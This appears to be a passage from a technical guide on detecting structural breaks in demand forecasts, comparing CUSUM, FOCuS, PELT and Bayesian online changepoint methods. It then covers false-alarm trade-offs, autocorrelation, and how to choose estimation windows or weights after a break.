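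Two options in the package suit demand data. The first treats observations as Poisson counts with a known baseline that varies over time, so a platform could enter the usual count for each hour and look for a proportional change across all hours. The second sets a minimum strength for a change, so that slow drift does not trigger alarms. In Romano and colleagues' example, the detector with this setting no longer responded to a smooth wave in the mean but still flagged two short, sharp anomalies. This only partly suits a retraining system, because a short anomaly is not a structural break.

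### Monitoring with a widening boundary

Chu and colleagues developed the other solution to repeated testing, a threshold that rises as the data accumulate. Their approach starts with a training period of m observations in which the forecaster assumes that no break occurred. The forecaster fits a regression to this period and estimates the standard deviation σ̂ of its errors. For each later observation, the model forecasts one step ahead from all earlier data. Dividing the forecast error by a factor slightly above 1, which allows for uncertainty in the estimated coefficients, gives the recursive residual w_t. The detector adds up the residuals since the end of training:

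Q_t = (w_{m+1} + … + w_t) / σ̂

Unlike Page's sum, this one has no floor at zero and no k. The forecaster chooses α, the acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm. In the version that Otto and Breitung (2020), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, set out, the detector raises an alarm when

|Q_t| > √( t × [ln(t/m) + 2 ln(1/α)] )

With 180 days of training and α = 5%, the boundary starts at 33 and rises to 36 after another 30 days, 49 after 180 and 83 after 720. Without a break, the standard deviation of the sum after 720 days is about 27. The boundary must grow a little faster than √t, because otherwise the sum would eventually cross it even without a break, by the law of the iterated logarithm. The 5% false-alarm probability covers the entire future run, but it is a large-sample result and holds only approximately after a short training period.

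This guarantee slows detection, especially of late breaks. Suppose the model is a mean updated each day, and a break raises the daily errors by one standard deviation. The expected sum takes about six weeks to reach the boundary if the break comes right after training, but about three months if it comes two years later, because the boundary is much higher by then and the sum includes two years of residuals that carry no information about the break. Otto and Breitung propose adding up the residuals backwards from the latest one, over every possible starting date, so that the post-break residuals come first. They call this version the stacked backward CUSUM and find that it has much shorter delays in monitoring.

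Closed-end monitoring fixes an end date in advance and limits the probability of a false alarm up to that date, which is enough for a platform that plans to refit its model every quarter. Open-end monitoring has no end date, so it must limit that probability for all time. In *Real-Time Monitoring with RCA Models*, Horváth and Trapani (2025) prove such guarantees in both settings for an autoregression whose coefficients vary randomly, using either ordinary or Page-type sums.

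Summing plain residuals can miss some breaks completely. If ice-cream orders become more sensitive to temperature while the average day's orders stay the same, the residuals are positive on hot days and negative on cold ones, so they cancel. Otto and Breitung multiply each residual by the predictors before summing, so that hot and cold days push the temperature sum in the same direction. Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues (2005), in *Monitoring structural change in dynamic econometric models*, also study detectors that track the estimated coefficients.

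The scheme depends heavily on the training period. If that period contains an undetected break or an exceptional December, σ̂ is too large and later breaks look small by comparison. The forecaster therefore needs to check the training data beforehand, and can use an offline method to do so.

A break may affect many series at about the same time. Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009), in *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, extend the scheme to this case by removing the correlation between the series' residuals, computing a sum for each series and monitoring the largest sum. Monitoring more series makes a false alarm more likely, so the boundary must be higher. To keep the overall false-alarm probability at 5% across 294 areas, the probability for each area can be only about 0.017%, which raises the starting boundary in the example from 33 to 56. In most of their simulations,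 the combined detector still found breaks more often and faster than a single-series detector, provided that enough of the series broke together. They applied it to about 80 components of the UK retail prices index and found a possible break in 2005 that single-series methods missed, although they call the evidence for it less than overwhelming.

### PELT: an offline method run batch by batch

Offline methods usually choose the set of break dates that minimises the sum of a cost for each segment and a penalty β for each break. A segment's cost measures how badly a single set of parameters fits it. For a change in mean, the cost can be the sum of squared deviations from the segment's own mean. A common penalty is p ln n, where n is the number of observations and p is the number of parameters that a break adds.

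In the example with ten counts, the standardised values have a cost of 7.6 when treated as a single regime. A break after the fifth count reduces the cost to 2.7 but adds two parameters, a date and a new mean. The penalty for these is 2 ln 10 = 4.6, which brings the total to 7.3. This is slightly less than 7.6, so the method reports a break. One hour earlier, with only the first nine counts and the same penalty, the total would have been 6.7 without a break and 7.2 with one, so the method would not have reported a break.

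A series of n observations has 2^(n−1) possible segmentations, far too many to try one by one. Dynamic programming avoids this by building on the best solutions for shorter series. If F(s) is the lowest total for the first s observations, then

F(s) = min over t < s of [ F(t) + C(t+1, …, s) + β ]

where t is the date of the last break, C is the cost of the segment after it, and F(0) = −β so that the first segment carries no penalty. The computer works through s = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each step it tries every earlier t, which for a year of hourly counts, 15 a day, means about 15 million trials.

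Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, make the search faster with a method called PELT, for Pruned Exact Linear Time. It drops a candidate t permanently if, at some later s,

F(t) + C(t+1, …, s) ≥ F(s)

This holds for any cost that cannot rise when a segment is split in two, such as the sum of squares. If the condition is met, adding a break at s gives a total at least as low as keeping t as the last break, whatever data come later. PELT therefore finds the same minimum as the full search.

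Unlike FOCuS, PELT discards a date because a later break has made it irrelevant, so it saves the most computing time when breaks are frequent. Killick and colleagues prove that the expected computing time grows in proportion to the length of the series if the number of breaks does too and certain other conditions hold. In a long stream with few breaks, PELT discards few dates, and in the worst case the time grows with the square of the length. Even with a fixed number of breaks, though, PELT was substantially faster than the full search in their simulations.

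An older and usually faster method, binary segmentation, finds the best single break, splits the series there and repeats the search in each part. It can miss the best overall solution because it never revises an earlier split. Killick and colleagues looked for changes between stormy and calm periods in hourly North Atlantic wave heights from 2005 to 2012. PELT found 17 changes, while binary segmentation found 6 and none between 2008 and 2012, even though winters are regularly stormier than summers.

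To use PELT on a stream, a platform can rerun it each time a batch arrives and raise an alarm when a new last break appears. The pseudo-code in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) shows that PELT finds the best segmentation of the series up to each point as it runs, so the platform can store those results and the surviving candidate breaks and continue with the new batch instead of starting over. This requires a constant penalty, but p ln n changes as the series grows. Hu and colleagues adapt PELT in a similar way for their UK system, applying it to batches of forecast losses.

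Batch-by-batch PELT has two drawbacks as an alarm. First, its penalty does not correspond to a stated false-alarm probability, and each rerun adds another chance of a false break. Second, the break dates are provisional. A break reported on Monday night can move or vanish when more data arrive on Tuesday, and by then the platform may already have retrained its model.

Outliers can also produce false breaks. If a year of daily data contains a single day five standard deviations above the mean, giving that day its own segment lowers the cost by about 25. The penalty for the two extra breaks is only 2 × 2 ln 365 = 23.6, so PELT reports both. A minimum segment length is easy to add and prevents this, but it delays the detection of real breaks.

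### Bayesian online detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for every possible run length r, the time since the last break. Before seeing the data, the forecaster chooses a hazard H, the probability of a break at each step. If a break is equally likely at every step and breaks are λ observations apart on average, H is 1/λ. For daily share returns, Adams and MacKay set λ to 250, about one year of trading.

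The forecaster also needs a model of the data within a regime and a prior distribution for its parameters. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm updates the probabilities in four steps:

1. For each run length r, calculate π(r), the probability (or density) of the new observation given only the data from that run.
2. Let each run continue. The weight of run length r + 1 is P(r) × π(r) × (1 − H).
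3. Let each run end. The weight of run length 0 is the sum of P(r) × π(r) × H over all r.
4. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1, and add the observation to the stored totals for each run.

To apply this to the ten counts, suppose that demand has long averaged 100, that H is 1/100, and that the mean after a break is normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 40. The probability that a break has occurred since the start of the table is 3% after the fifth count, 11% after the eighth, 32% after the ninth and 61% after the tenth. The most likely date for the break is right after the fifth count, but its probability is only 21%. The probability that the break fell within one count of that date is 42%.

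With a constant hazard, the probability of run length 0 is exactly H after every update, here 1%, because steps 2 and 3 multiply the same sum by 1 − H and by H. A forecaster therefore can't use a high probability of run length 0 as an alarm. The evidence for a break appears later, when probability shifts from the long run length to short but growing ones. A usable alarm rule is something like "the run is probably shorter than a week", and the forecaster has to choose both the cutoff length and the required probability.

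The algorithm can also forecast without an alarm. It makes a forecast for each run length and averages them, weighting each by the current probability of that run length. After the tenth count, the forecast is about 116 parcels, roughly halfway between the old level and the new one. The uncertainty around the forecast widens after a likely break, because a short run contains little data. Adams and MacKay show this for 4,050 measurements taken during the drilling of a well, where the mean jumps as the drill passes from one layer of rock to another.

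Each observation adds one more possible run length, so storage and computing time per step grow with the series. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the tail of run lengths whose total probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001, which keeps both roughly proportional, on average, to the typical length of a regime. Their model also assumes that the parameters of each regime are independent of those of the one before, which is a strong assumption when demand returns to an earlier level, as in the university town at the start of term.

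### An alarm, a date or a probability

| Method | The forecaster chooses | The system stores | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Normal mean and variance, expected shift, threshold | One sum for each direction | Alarm, with a rough date from the last zero |
| FOCuS | Type of distribution, threshold | Running totals for a few candidate dates | Test statistic and most likely date |
| Widening boundary | Stable training period, regression, false-alarm probability | Current estimates and one sum | Alarm |
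| PELT | Segment cost, penalty | Best totals so far, last breaks and surviving candidates | Dates of all breaks, open to revision |
| Bayesian | Model within a regime, prior, hazard | Probability and totals for each run length | Probability of each date, and a forecast |

In their basic forms, these methods assume that the standardised errors are independent, and the false-alarm rates can be far off if they are not. Only the widening boundary has a formula that limits false alarms over an unlimited run. For FOCuS, a simulated threshold limits them over a fixed number of observations, if the simulated data resemble the real data. One way to get such data is to resample a stable period of the stream's own past. Romano and colleagues did this with the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They set the threshold using games up to 2010, and the detector then found a change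 in the 2014–15 season, when LeBron James returned.

A system that retrains on post-break data needs a date for the break as well as an alarm. Eklund and colleagues use a widening boundary and take the date of the alarm as the date of the break, because the delay is hard to estimate. In the ten-count example, this would discard nearly all of the post-break counts. Using the last zero of the CUSUM or the best date from FOCuS would keep all five, but a date estimated too early would include data from before the break. The Bayesian probability that no break has happened at all is 39%, which shows how real this risk is so soon after a break.

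## How fast is a break detected, and how many alarms are false?

A lower threshold lets a detector catch breaks sooner, but it also produces more alarms when nothing has changed. Statisticians describe this trade-off with two averages, which Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, define as follows. Let T be the number of the observation at which the alarm comes. The average run length to a false alarm is the expected value of T in a stream that never changes. If a break follows observation k, the average detection delay is

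E[T − k | T > k]

Detection delay is the expected number of observations from the break to the alarm, given that no false alarm came first. The delay can depend on when the break occurs, so Polunchenko and Raghavan compare detectors at the least favourable break time.

### One threshold, two averages

The table gives average run lengths for a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 when the errors are independent and normally distributed. The values for h = 4 come from a 1982 article by Lucas and Crosier. Knoth reproduces them in the manual page for the R function *xcusum.arl*. The others come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The last column is for a simpler rule that flags any single error more than three standard deviations from zero.

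| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 | Single-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 168 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 26.6 | 38.0 | 155 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

In the ten-count example of the previous section, demand jumped by 1.5 standard deviations and the alarm came after five more counts. The published average delay for a jump of that size is 4.75 counts at h = 4. All these delays are for a sum that is at zero when the break comes, which is the slowest case for CUSUM. The single-error rule is faster only for very large shifts.

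False alarms occur almost at random, so the number per stream varies widely around the average. At h = 5, about 37% of stable streams have no false alarms in 465 observations, while others have two or three.

Fewer false alarms cost surprisingly little extra delay when the break is large. Polunchenko and Raghavan give the theoretical limit: when false alarms are rare, even the best detector has a worst-case delay of about

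ln(γ) / I

where γ is the average run length to a false alarm and I measures how much evidence each post-break observation adds. For normal errors, I is half the squared shift. With a shift of one standard deviation, cutting false alarms by a factor of ten therefore adds about 4.6 observations to the delay. With half that shift, it adds about 18.

A platform that acts on alarms only at night gains little from lowering the threshold from h = 5 to h = 4. The lower threshold detects a break two hourly counts sooner, in a day of 15 counts. If breaks are equally likely to start at any hour, the alarm comes one night earlier for about 13% of them, while false alarms nearly triple.

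### Hundreds of streams

At h = 5, there is one false alarm every 465 observations, or one a month for an area with 15 counts a day. The platform's 294 areas produce 4,410 counts a day, so it would get about nine false alarms daily at h = 5, and 26 at h = 4. If each area has two real breaks a year, the platform has about 1.6 a day, so about six in seven alarms would be false at h = 5.

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. In the table below, the first two rows give published CUSUM run lengths. The last two use Siegmund's approximation, which closely reproduces those published values.

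| h | False alarms, 294 areas | Delay for a shift of 1 SD | Delay for a shift of 0.5 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 a day | 8 counts | 27 counts |
| 5 | 9 a day | 10 counts | 38 counts |
| 7.2 | 1 a day | 15 counts | 70 counts |
| 10.6 | 1 a month | 22 counts | 138 counts |

If the platform raises its alarm threshold enough to cut false alarms from nine a day to one a month, it detects a shift of one standard deviation less than a day later. For a shift half as large, the same change increases the detection delay from two and a half days to more than nine. A strict threshold is therefore a good choice if small shifts do little harm to the forecasts.

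Pooling evidence across areas helps detect small breaks that affect many areas at once. If demand rises by a quarter of a standard deviation in each of 36 areas, a CUSUM on a single area with h = 4 takes 74 counts on average to detect it. If the errors are independent between areas, the average of the 36 standardised errors has a standard deviation of 1/6, so the same rise is 1.5 standard deviations of the average. A CUSUM on the average then takes about five counts. But areas share weather and football matches, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, the rise is only 0.53 standard deviations of the average and the delay is about 24 counts, which is about a third of the single-area delay.

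Pooling works badly for a break in one area, because averaging over 36 areas divides the break's size by 36 but the noise by only six. A platform therefore needs area-level detectors as well. Instead of averaging, the software of Romano and colleagues can test the series jointly, allowing each to change by a different amount. Its basic model assumes that the series are independent, and the computation per observation grows roughly as (ln n)^d for d series, so it suits a handful of areas better than 294.

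Another approach is to control the share of alarms that are false, called the false discovery rate. Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. Each night, the platform calculates a p-value for each of the 294 areas, which is the probability of a detector value at least this high if nothing has changed. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is no greater than i × q/294, where q is the acceptable share of false alarms, and raises an alarm for the first i areas. With q = 10%, a lone area needs a p-value below 0.00034, but if twenty areas look suspicious on the same night, each needs a p-value below 0.0068. The threshold is therefore easier to meet when a break hits a whole city than on a quiet night.

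The guarantee holds for each night separately. On a night without breaks, every alarm is false, so the procedure limits the chance of any alarm to 10%. Over a year without breaks, that still allows false alarms on about 36 nights. A detector value that is high by chance tonight will probably still be high tomorrow, so false alarms also tend to occur on consecutive nights. The original proof assumes independent p-values, but later work extended it to some kinds of positive dependence.

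### Autocorrelation

All these calculations assume independent errors. If each hour's error tends to resemble the previous one, a few high errors in a row are weaker evidence of a break, because a single disturbance may have caused them all. Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, explain that positive autocorrelation usually increases the variance of the monitored statistic, so a threshold calculated for independent errors is too low.

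Positive correlation between successive errors raises the false-alarm rate of a test that assumes they are independent. If the errors follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient φ, the standard deviation of a long sum of them is √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) times its value for independent errors. This factor is 1.29 when φ is 0.25, a typical correlation in the UK parcel data of Hu and colleagues. A test that flags sums beyond three standard deviations, calculated as if the errors were independent, would then have a false-alarm rate of 2% instead of 0.27%. When φ is 0.8, the factor is 3 and the rate is 32%.

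The usual remedies are to keep the original series and raise the threshold, or to fit a time-series model and monitor its one-step errors, which are roughly independent if the model is right. *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) describes a drawback of the second remedy. Only the first error contains the whole jump. Later errors contain only the fraction 1 − φ of it, because the forecasts absorb the rest. If the detector misses the jump in the first error, it is hard to detect in the later ones.

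Strong autocorrelation can greatly slow detection. Chin and Apley simulated detectors that were each set to give a false alarm about every 500 observations. The best exponentially weighted chart took 5.5 observations to detect a shift of 1.5 standard deviations of the one-step errors when the data were independent, and 130 when φ was 0.9. Demand errors with a correlation of 0.25 are much closer to the independent case, because three quarters of the shift remains visible. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) likewise finds that ignoring mild autocorrelation loses little or no power, provided the user resets the threshold to allow for it.

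Larsen and colleagues use the uneven pattern in the errors. For each possible break date in a moving window, they weight the first error fully and later ones by the fraction of the shift that should remain. In simulations with 20,000 runs per setting, their method detected breaks about as fast as a well-tuned CUSUM and was more likely to find the correct date.

Breaks and autocorrelation are also easy to confuse during training. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) gives an example with three true level shifts and an autoregressive coefficient of 0.7. A standard model-selection criterion gave a slightly better score to a model without shifts, in which the shifts were treated as extra autocorrelation and the estimated coefficient rose to 0.75. A threshold based on that estimate would be too high.

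### Two methods from 2026

*An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) extends FOCuS to autoregressions of any order p. Its test, AR(p)-FOCuS, also looks for a full shift in the first one-step error followed by smaller shifts, but it considers every past date as a possible break and every size of shift. It treats breaks within the last p observations separately and prunes older dates as FOCuS does.

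In the main simulations, each stream had 10,000 observations, random shocks of variance 1, and a shift of size 5 halfway through. The streams followed first-, second- or third-order autoregressive models, with coefficients from 0.2 to 0.95 in the first-order cases. The researchers set the threshold for a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole stream and ran 100 replications. They compared the new test with FOCuS applied to the raw data and to one-step errors. With known coefficients, all three methods performed about equally under weak autocorrelation, and the new test's speed advantage grew as autocorrelation increased.

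The advantage depends on good estimates of the coefficients. With strong autocorrelation and a short training period, the new test did worse than plain FOCuS. Assuming too many lags worsened performance only slightly, and less than assuming too few did. The experiments on the number of lags used 4,000 training observations, which would take a platform with 15 counts a day almost nine months to collect.

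Fan and colleagues also applied the three methods to three series of telecommunications data, each with about 800,000 observations. They trained on 1,000 observations and set the thresholds for a 1% chance of a false alarm across a million observations.

| Series | Changes found by FOCuS | FOCuS on one-step errors | AR(p)-FOCuS | Delay on shared changes: FOCuS | AR(p)-FOCuS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
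| 1 | 889 | 3,100 | 4,030 | 29.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 813 | 2,672 | 2,697 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1,340 | 2,519 | 2,890 | 42.0 | 6.4 |

The delays cover only changes that both methods found, and each delay is measured from the earlier of the two estimated dates. Nobody knows the true changes in these data, so a method that finds more changes is not necessarily more accurate. Many of the changes are the start or end of a brief anomaly, which is rarely a reason to retrain a demand model.

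Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Online Change-Point Detection in Linear Regression with Autoregressive Errors*, use a Bayesian method that allows for predictors. For each new batch, it calculates the probabilities that only the regression coefficients have changed, that only the error variance has changed, that both have, and that neither has. It gives less weight to old information about whatever seems to have changed.

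The first experiment used stable data with 50 regression coefficients and 50 autoregressive lags, and the method raised an alarm when the probability of a change exceeded 0.5. In 200 streams of 50,000 observations, it gave two false alarms in 19,800 batch-to-batch transitions. The second experiment had sixteen scenarios with 200 replications each, covering every combination of two stream lengths (25,000 and 50,000), four or ten breaks, strong or weak breaks, and strong or weak autocorrelation. The method found 98.99% of the 22,400 breaks. A version that had to reset both sets of parameters together found only 58.54%, mainly because it missed most of the changes in variance.

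In the second experiment, Jeong and colleagues replaced the 0.5 threshold with new thresholds, chosen so that at most 5% of 400 stable streams raised any alarm. In two of the four groups of streams, the threshold for a change in coefficients was below one in a million. On fresh stable streams, the method's false-alarm rate was between 4% and 10%, and rates across all three methods tested ranged from 2% to 11%. The two false alarms in 19,800 transitions and the 98.99% detection rate therefore come from different settings and cannot be expected together.

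The simulations compared the new method with a version of FOCuS and an older regression monitor called fxmonitor, neither of which modelled the autocorrelation. FOCuS nearly matched the new method in several scenarios but missed many more breaks when strong autocorrelation coincided with weak breaks and the shorter stream. The new method usually raised the alarm at the end of the first batch after the break, but a batch was 250 observations, or almost 17 days of hourly parcel counts. All simulated breaks fell exactly between two batches, so the method was never tested on a batch containing data from before and after a break.

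### Cycles and small counts

Daily and weekly cycles cause false alarms if the forecasting model captures them badly. Suppose a model without weekday effects produces forecasts that are 0.8 standard deviations too low throughout Friday and Saturday. With k = 0.5, the upper CUSUM climbs by 0.3 per count on average, or about 9 over the 30 counts in those two days. At h = 5, it would raise an alarm on most weekends, although the weekly pattern has not changed.

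Methods that allow the mean to drift between breaks can still report false breaks. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) tested such a method on a smooth wave with independent noise. When the wave was slow and contained no breaks, the method wrongly modeled it as pure autocorrelation in about half of the simulations and reported more false breaks.

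The spread of the errors also has a cycle. If the standard deviation is 3 parcels at 9am and 25 at 8pm, dividing every error by 15 makes ordinary evenings look unusual and hides morning breaks. The platform should divide each error by the usual spread for that hour. If it resamples stable data to set the threshold, it should draw whole weeks, which preserve the cycle and most of the autocorrelation.

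Quiet hours cause a different problem, because small counts are far from normally distributed. If an area averages 0.5 orders an hour with Poisson variation, the standard deviation is 0.71, and three orders in one hour are 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The probability of a value at least that high is 0.02% under a normal distribution but 1.4% under the Poisson. The normal-based CUSUM is also slow to detect a drop. If orders stop, each empty hour adds only 0.21 to the lower sum, so an alarm at h = 5 takes 25 hours of trading. The Poisson detector of Romano and colleagues uses the correct probabilities if the counts are Poisson, and the package also includes a detector for streams that fit no standard distribution. Alternatively, the platform can use daily totals, which are closer to normal but delay the alarm until closing time.

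### Events that look like breaks

A detector can also respond correctly to a real but temporary change. A promotion from Thursday to Sunday that raises demand by one standard deviation lasts 60 counts, so a CUSUM at h = 5 will almost certainly raise an alarm, after about ten counts on average. If the platform retrains on the promotion's data, its forecasts will be too high on Monday, and the detector may then report a break in the opposite direction. Holidays cause the same problem, especially those whose dates change from year to year, such as Easter. If the forecasting model uses a calendar to account for the effects of promotions and holidays, most of these alarms won't occur. If it doesn't account for them, the platform can at least pause the detector on those days.

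Stockouts are harder to handle because the data record sales rather than demand. If a shop can sell at most 100 units a day and demand jumps from 95 to 130, recorded sales rise only to 100. If a late delivery leaves only 60 units on the shelf, sales fall to 60 with no change in demand. The same happens when a bike-share station is empty or a delivery platform runs out of couriers and stops accepting orders. A delivery forecast that is too low can seem accurate because the planner books too few couriers, the platform turns orders away, and the recorded count matches the forecast. The platform should record when it hit a limit and treat those counts as lower bounds on demand, or at least leave them out of the detector.

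Data faults can look like almost any break. A failed feed may enter as zeros, a repeated upload doubles the counts, and a clock error shifts the whole daily pattern by an hour without changing the total. Pooling makes a fault look more like a real break, because a fault in a shared system affects every area at the same time. An independent record, such as the number of card payments, can distinguish a failed feed from a real collapse in orders. Filling gaps can also distort the data. In an application to Bitcoin prices, Jeong and colleagues replaced 39 missing half-hourly values with the usual value for that time of the week, and warn that this can make the data look less variable than they were.

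### Waiting for confirmation or acting at once

After an alarm, the platform can retrain immediately or wait for another day of data, and the better choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. In the earlier example, a forecast stuck at 100 after a jump to 130 cost 513 a day. At a threshold of h = 5, with 1.6 real breaks and 9.5 false alarms a day, retraining immediately is worthwhile only if a needless retraining costs less than 513 × 1.6/9.5, or roughly 90. At a threshold of 7.2, with one false alarm a day, the limit is roughly 800. False alarms can also make real breaks easier to miss. In the experiments of Jeong and colleagues, the two rival detectors stopped monitoring after every alarm until they had collected 1,000 new observations as a baseline.

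One confirmation rule is to retrain only if the next day's 15 errors average more than half a standard deviation in the same direction. If errors are independent, this rejects about 97% of false alarms and keeps about 97% of real shifts of one standard deviation. False alarms across the 294 areas fall from nine a day to one every four days, but the average delay rises from 10 counts to 25. A threshold of about 8.6 would give the same false-alarm rate with a delay of only 18 counts. Raising the threshold is therefore better than waiting a day if random noise causes most of the false alarms.

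Confirmation is more useful against short events. If the app fails for two hours and each hour's count is five standard deviations below the forecast, the lower sum rises by 9, enough to exceed even the threshold of 8.6. The next day's errors are normal again, so the platform can dismiss the alarm. A four-day promotion would pass the same check, so the platform still needs the calendar.

A platform that retrains immediately can limit the damage by monitoring the retrained model more closely. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes Lucas and Crosier's technique for restarting a CUSUM after an adjustment that may not have worked. Both sums start at h/2 instead of zero. At h = 5, this reduces the average delay in detecting an error of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average run length to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

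## After an alarm, which data should the model be re-estimated on?

Only the observations since the break come from the current regime, but on the night of the alarm there may be just ten of them, and the mean of ten counts is a noisy estimate. The full history gives a much steadier estimate, but it mostly reflects the level of demand before the break.

### Bias against variance

Suppose demand fluctuates around a constant mean, with independent errors of variance s². After n1 observations the mean shifts by d, and n2 more observations follow, for a total of T = n1 + n2. Any forecast of the next observation has an expected squared error of at least s², because that observation's random error can't be predicted. The excess squared error is the amount above s².

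The post-break forecast is the mean of the n2 new observations. It has no bias, so its excess squared error is simply its variance:

s²/n2

The full-sample forecast is the mean of all T observations. Because n1 of them come from the old level, it misses the new level by (n1/T)·d on average. Its variance is only s²/T, so its excess squared error is

(n1/T)²d² + s²/T

The difference between the two variances is s²·n1/(n2·T). The forecasts are equally accurate when the squared bias equals that difference, which gives

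d² = s²T/(n1·n2)

If the shift is smaller than the critical shift, the full-sample forecast is more accurate even though the break is real. With a long pre-break history, T/n1 is close to 1, so the critical shift is about s/√n2. It falls as post-break data accumulate and hardly depends on the length of the pre-break history.

With n1 = 90 and n2 = 10, the formula gives d² = s²/9, so the critical shift is a third of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 20 parcels an hour, as in the earlier CUSUM example, the critical shift is 6.7 parcels an hour.

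A third option is to average the two forecasts with equal weights. The average has half the bias of the full-sample forecast, and its excess squared error in the example is 0.2025d² + 0.0325s². The table gives the excess squared error of each forecast as a percentage of s². Its last column uses the best possible weights, which are explained below.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Full-sample | Post-break | Equal weights | Optimal weights |
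|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.33 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 82.0 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 9.1 |
| 1.5 | 183.3 | 10.0 | 48.8 | 9.6 |

The equal-weight combination is the best of the first three options when the shift is between about 0.19 and 0.58 standard deviations. In general, that range runs from the critical shift divided by √3 to the critical shift times √3. For larger shifts, the post-break forecast is better. After a jump from 100 to 130 parcels, the full-sample forecast averages 103 and the post-break forecast 130, so the combination averages 116.5, which is 13.5 too low. This bias fades slowly. With 180 days of old data and four weeks of new data, the combination would still be 13 parcels too low on average. Hu and colleagues nevertheless use equal weights in their UK delivery system, where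 they use the full history to stabilise the forecasts.

### Choosing a window

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that the same trade-off holds for regressions with several predictors. Including some pre-break data is more attractive when the break is small, few observations have followed it, or the noise has increased.

The optimal window contains all the post-break data and some of the most recent pre-break data. For a shifted mean, the best share of old data in the window is s²/(2·n2·d²), where s² is the noise variance, n2 is the number of post-break observations and d is the size of the shift. With ten new observations and a shift of half a standard deviation, the share is 20%, or two to three old observations. This lowers the excess squared error from 10% of s² to 9%. If the shift is one standard deviation, the best window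 contains almost no old data. The formula requires d, which the forecaster has to estimate from the same ten noisy observations.

Cross-validation can choose the estimation data without a break date or an estimate of the break's size. The forecaster sets aside the latest part of the series, fits the model from every possible starting date, forecasts the reserved observations one at a time, and keeps the starting date with the lowest average loss. A platform could use its own cost function as the loss. The forecaster can instead average the forecasts from all the starting dates, again without a break date, weighting them equally or giving more weight to those that did better in cross-validation.

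Pesaran and Timmermann compared these methods in 5,000 simulations per setting. The simulated outcome depended on its own previous value and on one predictor. The table shows each method's mean squared error relative to that of the full-sample forecast, for a break after observation 75 of 100. The predictor's coefficient rises from 1 to 1.5 in the small break and from 1 to 2 in the large one. In the last column, the standard deviation of the noise quadruples and nothing else changes.

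| Method | No break | Small break | Large break | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break window, estimated date | 1.017 | 0.863 | 0.400 | 1.207 |
| Optimal window, estimated date | 1.017 | 0.876 | 0.429 | 1.191 |
| Cross-validated window, no date | 1.032 | 0.828 | 0.559 | 1.030 |
| Weighted average over windows, no date | 1.014 | 0.873 | 0.764 | 1.017 |
| Simple average over windows, no date | 1.030 | 0.791 | 0.563 | 1.038 |

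A simple average over windows did best when the break was small and hard to date, and the post-break window did best when the break was large. The "optimal" window did slightly worse than the post-break window after both breaks, because errors in the estimated date and size outweighed the theoretical gain. Cross-validation could not choose a window without pre-break data, because it reserved the last 25 observations, which were all the post-break ones, for evaluation and needed at least ten earlier ones for estimation. A platform that cross-validates the day after a break has the same problem.

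Newer methods also choose the window from the data. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) tests whether a longer window fits recent data nearly as well as a shorter one, and keeps the shorter one if the longer window's loss is higher by more than a threshold. In its example, the mean shifts halfway through 500 observations, and using all 500 rather than the latest 250 raises the average squared loss over those 250 by a quarter of the squared shift. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) studies regressions on factors, which condense many predictors into a few series. In simulations, its selected windows were about as accurate as the full sample when nothing changed, and cut the relative error by at least 0.28 when the parameters broke or drifted.

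### Weights instead of a window

A window either includes an observation fully or leaves it out. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive the weights that minimise the expected squared error. For a shift in the mean, let

ζ = n1·n2·d²/(T·s²)

This is the squared ratio of the actual shift to the critical shift. The weight of each observation is then

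- before the break: 1/[T(1 + ζ)]
- after the break: (1 + n1·d²/s²)/[T(1 + ζ)]

Every observation within a regime has the same weight, whereas exponential weighting reduces the weight steadily with age. In the example with 90 old and ten new observations, a shift of half a standard deviation gives each new observation 23.5 times the weight of an old one, but the old ones together still have 28% of the total weight.

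The same forecast is a weighted average that gives the full-sample forecast a weight of 1/(1 + ζ) and the post-break forecast the rest. Equal weights are therefore optimal only at the critical shift, where ζ = 1. The weight on the full sample should also fall as new data arrive. With 180 days of history, 15 counts a day and a shift of half a standard deviation, it should be about 21% one day after the break and 4% after a week. A system that fixes the weights on the night of the alarm will therefore give the full sample too much weight in the following days.

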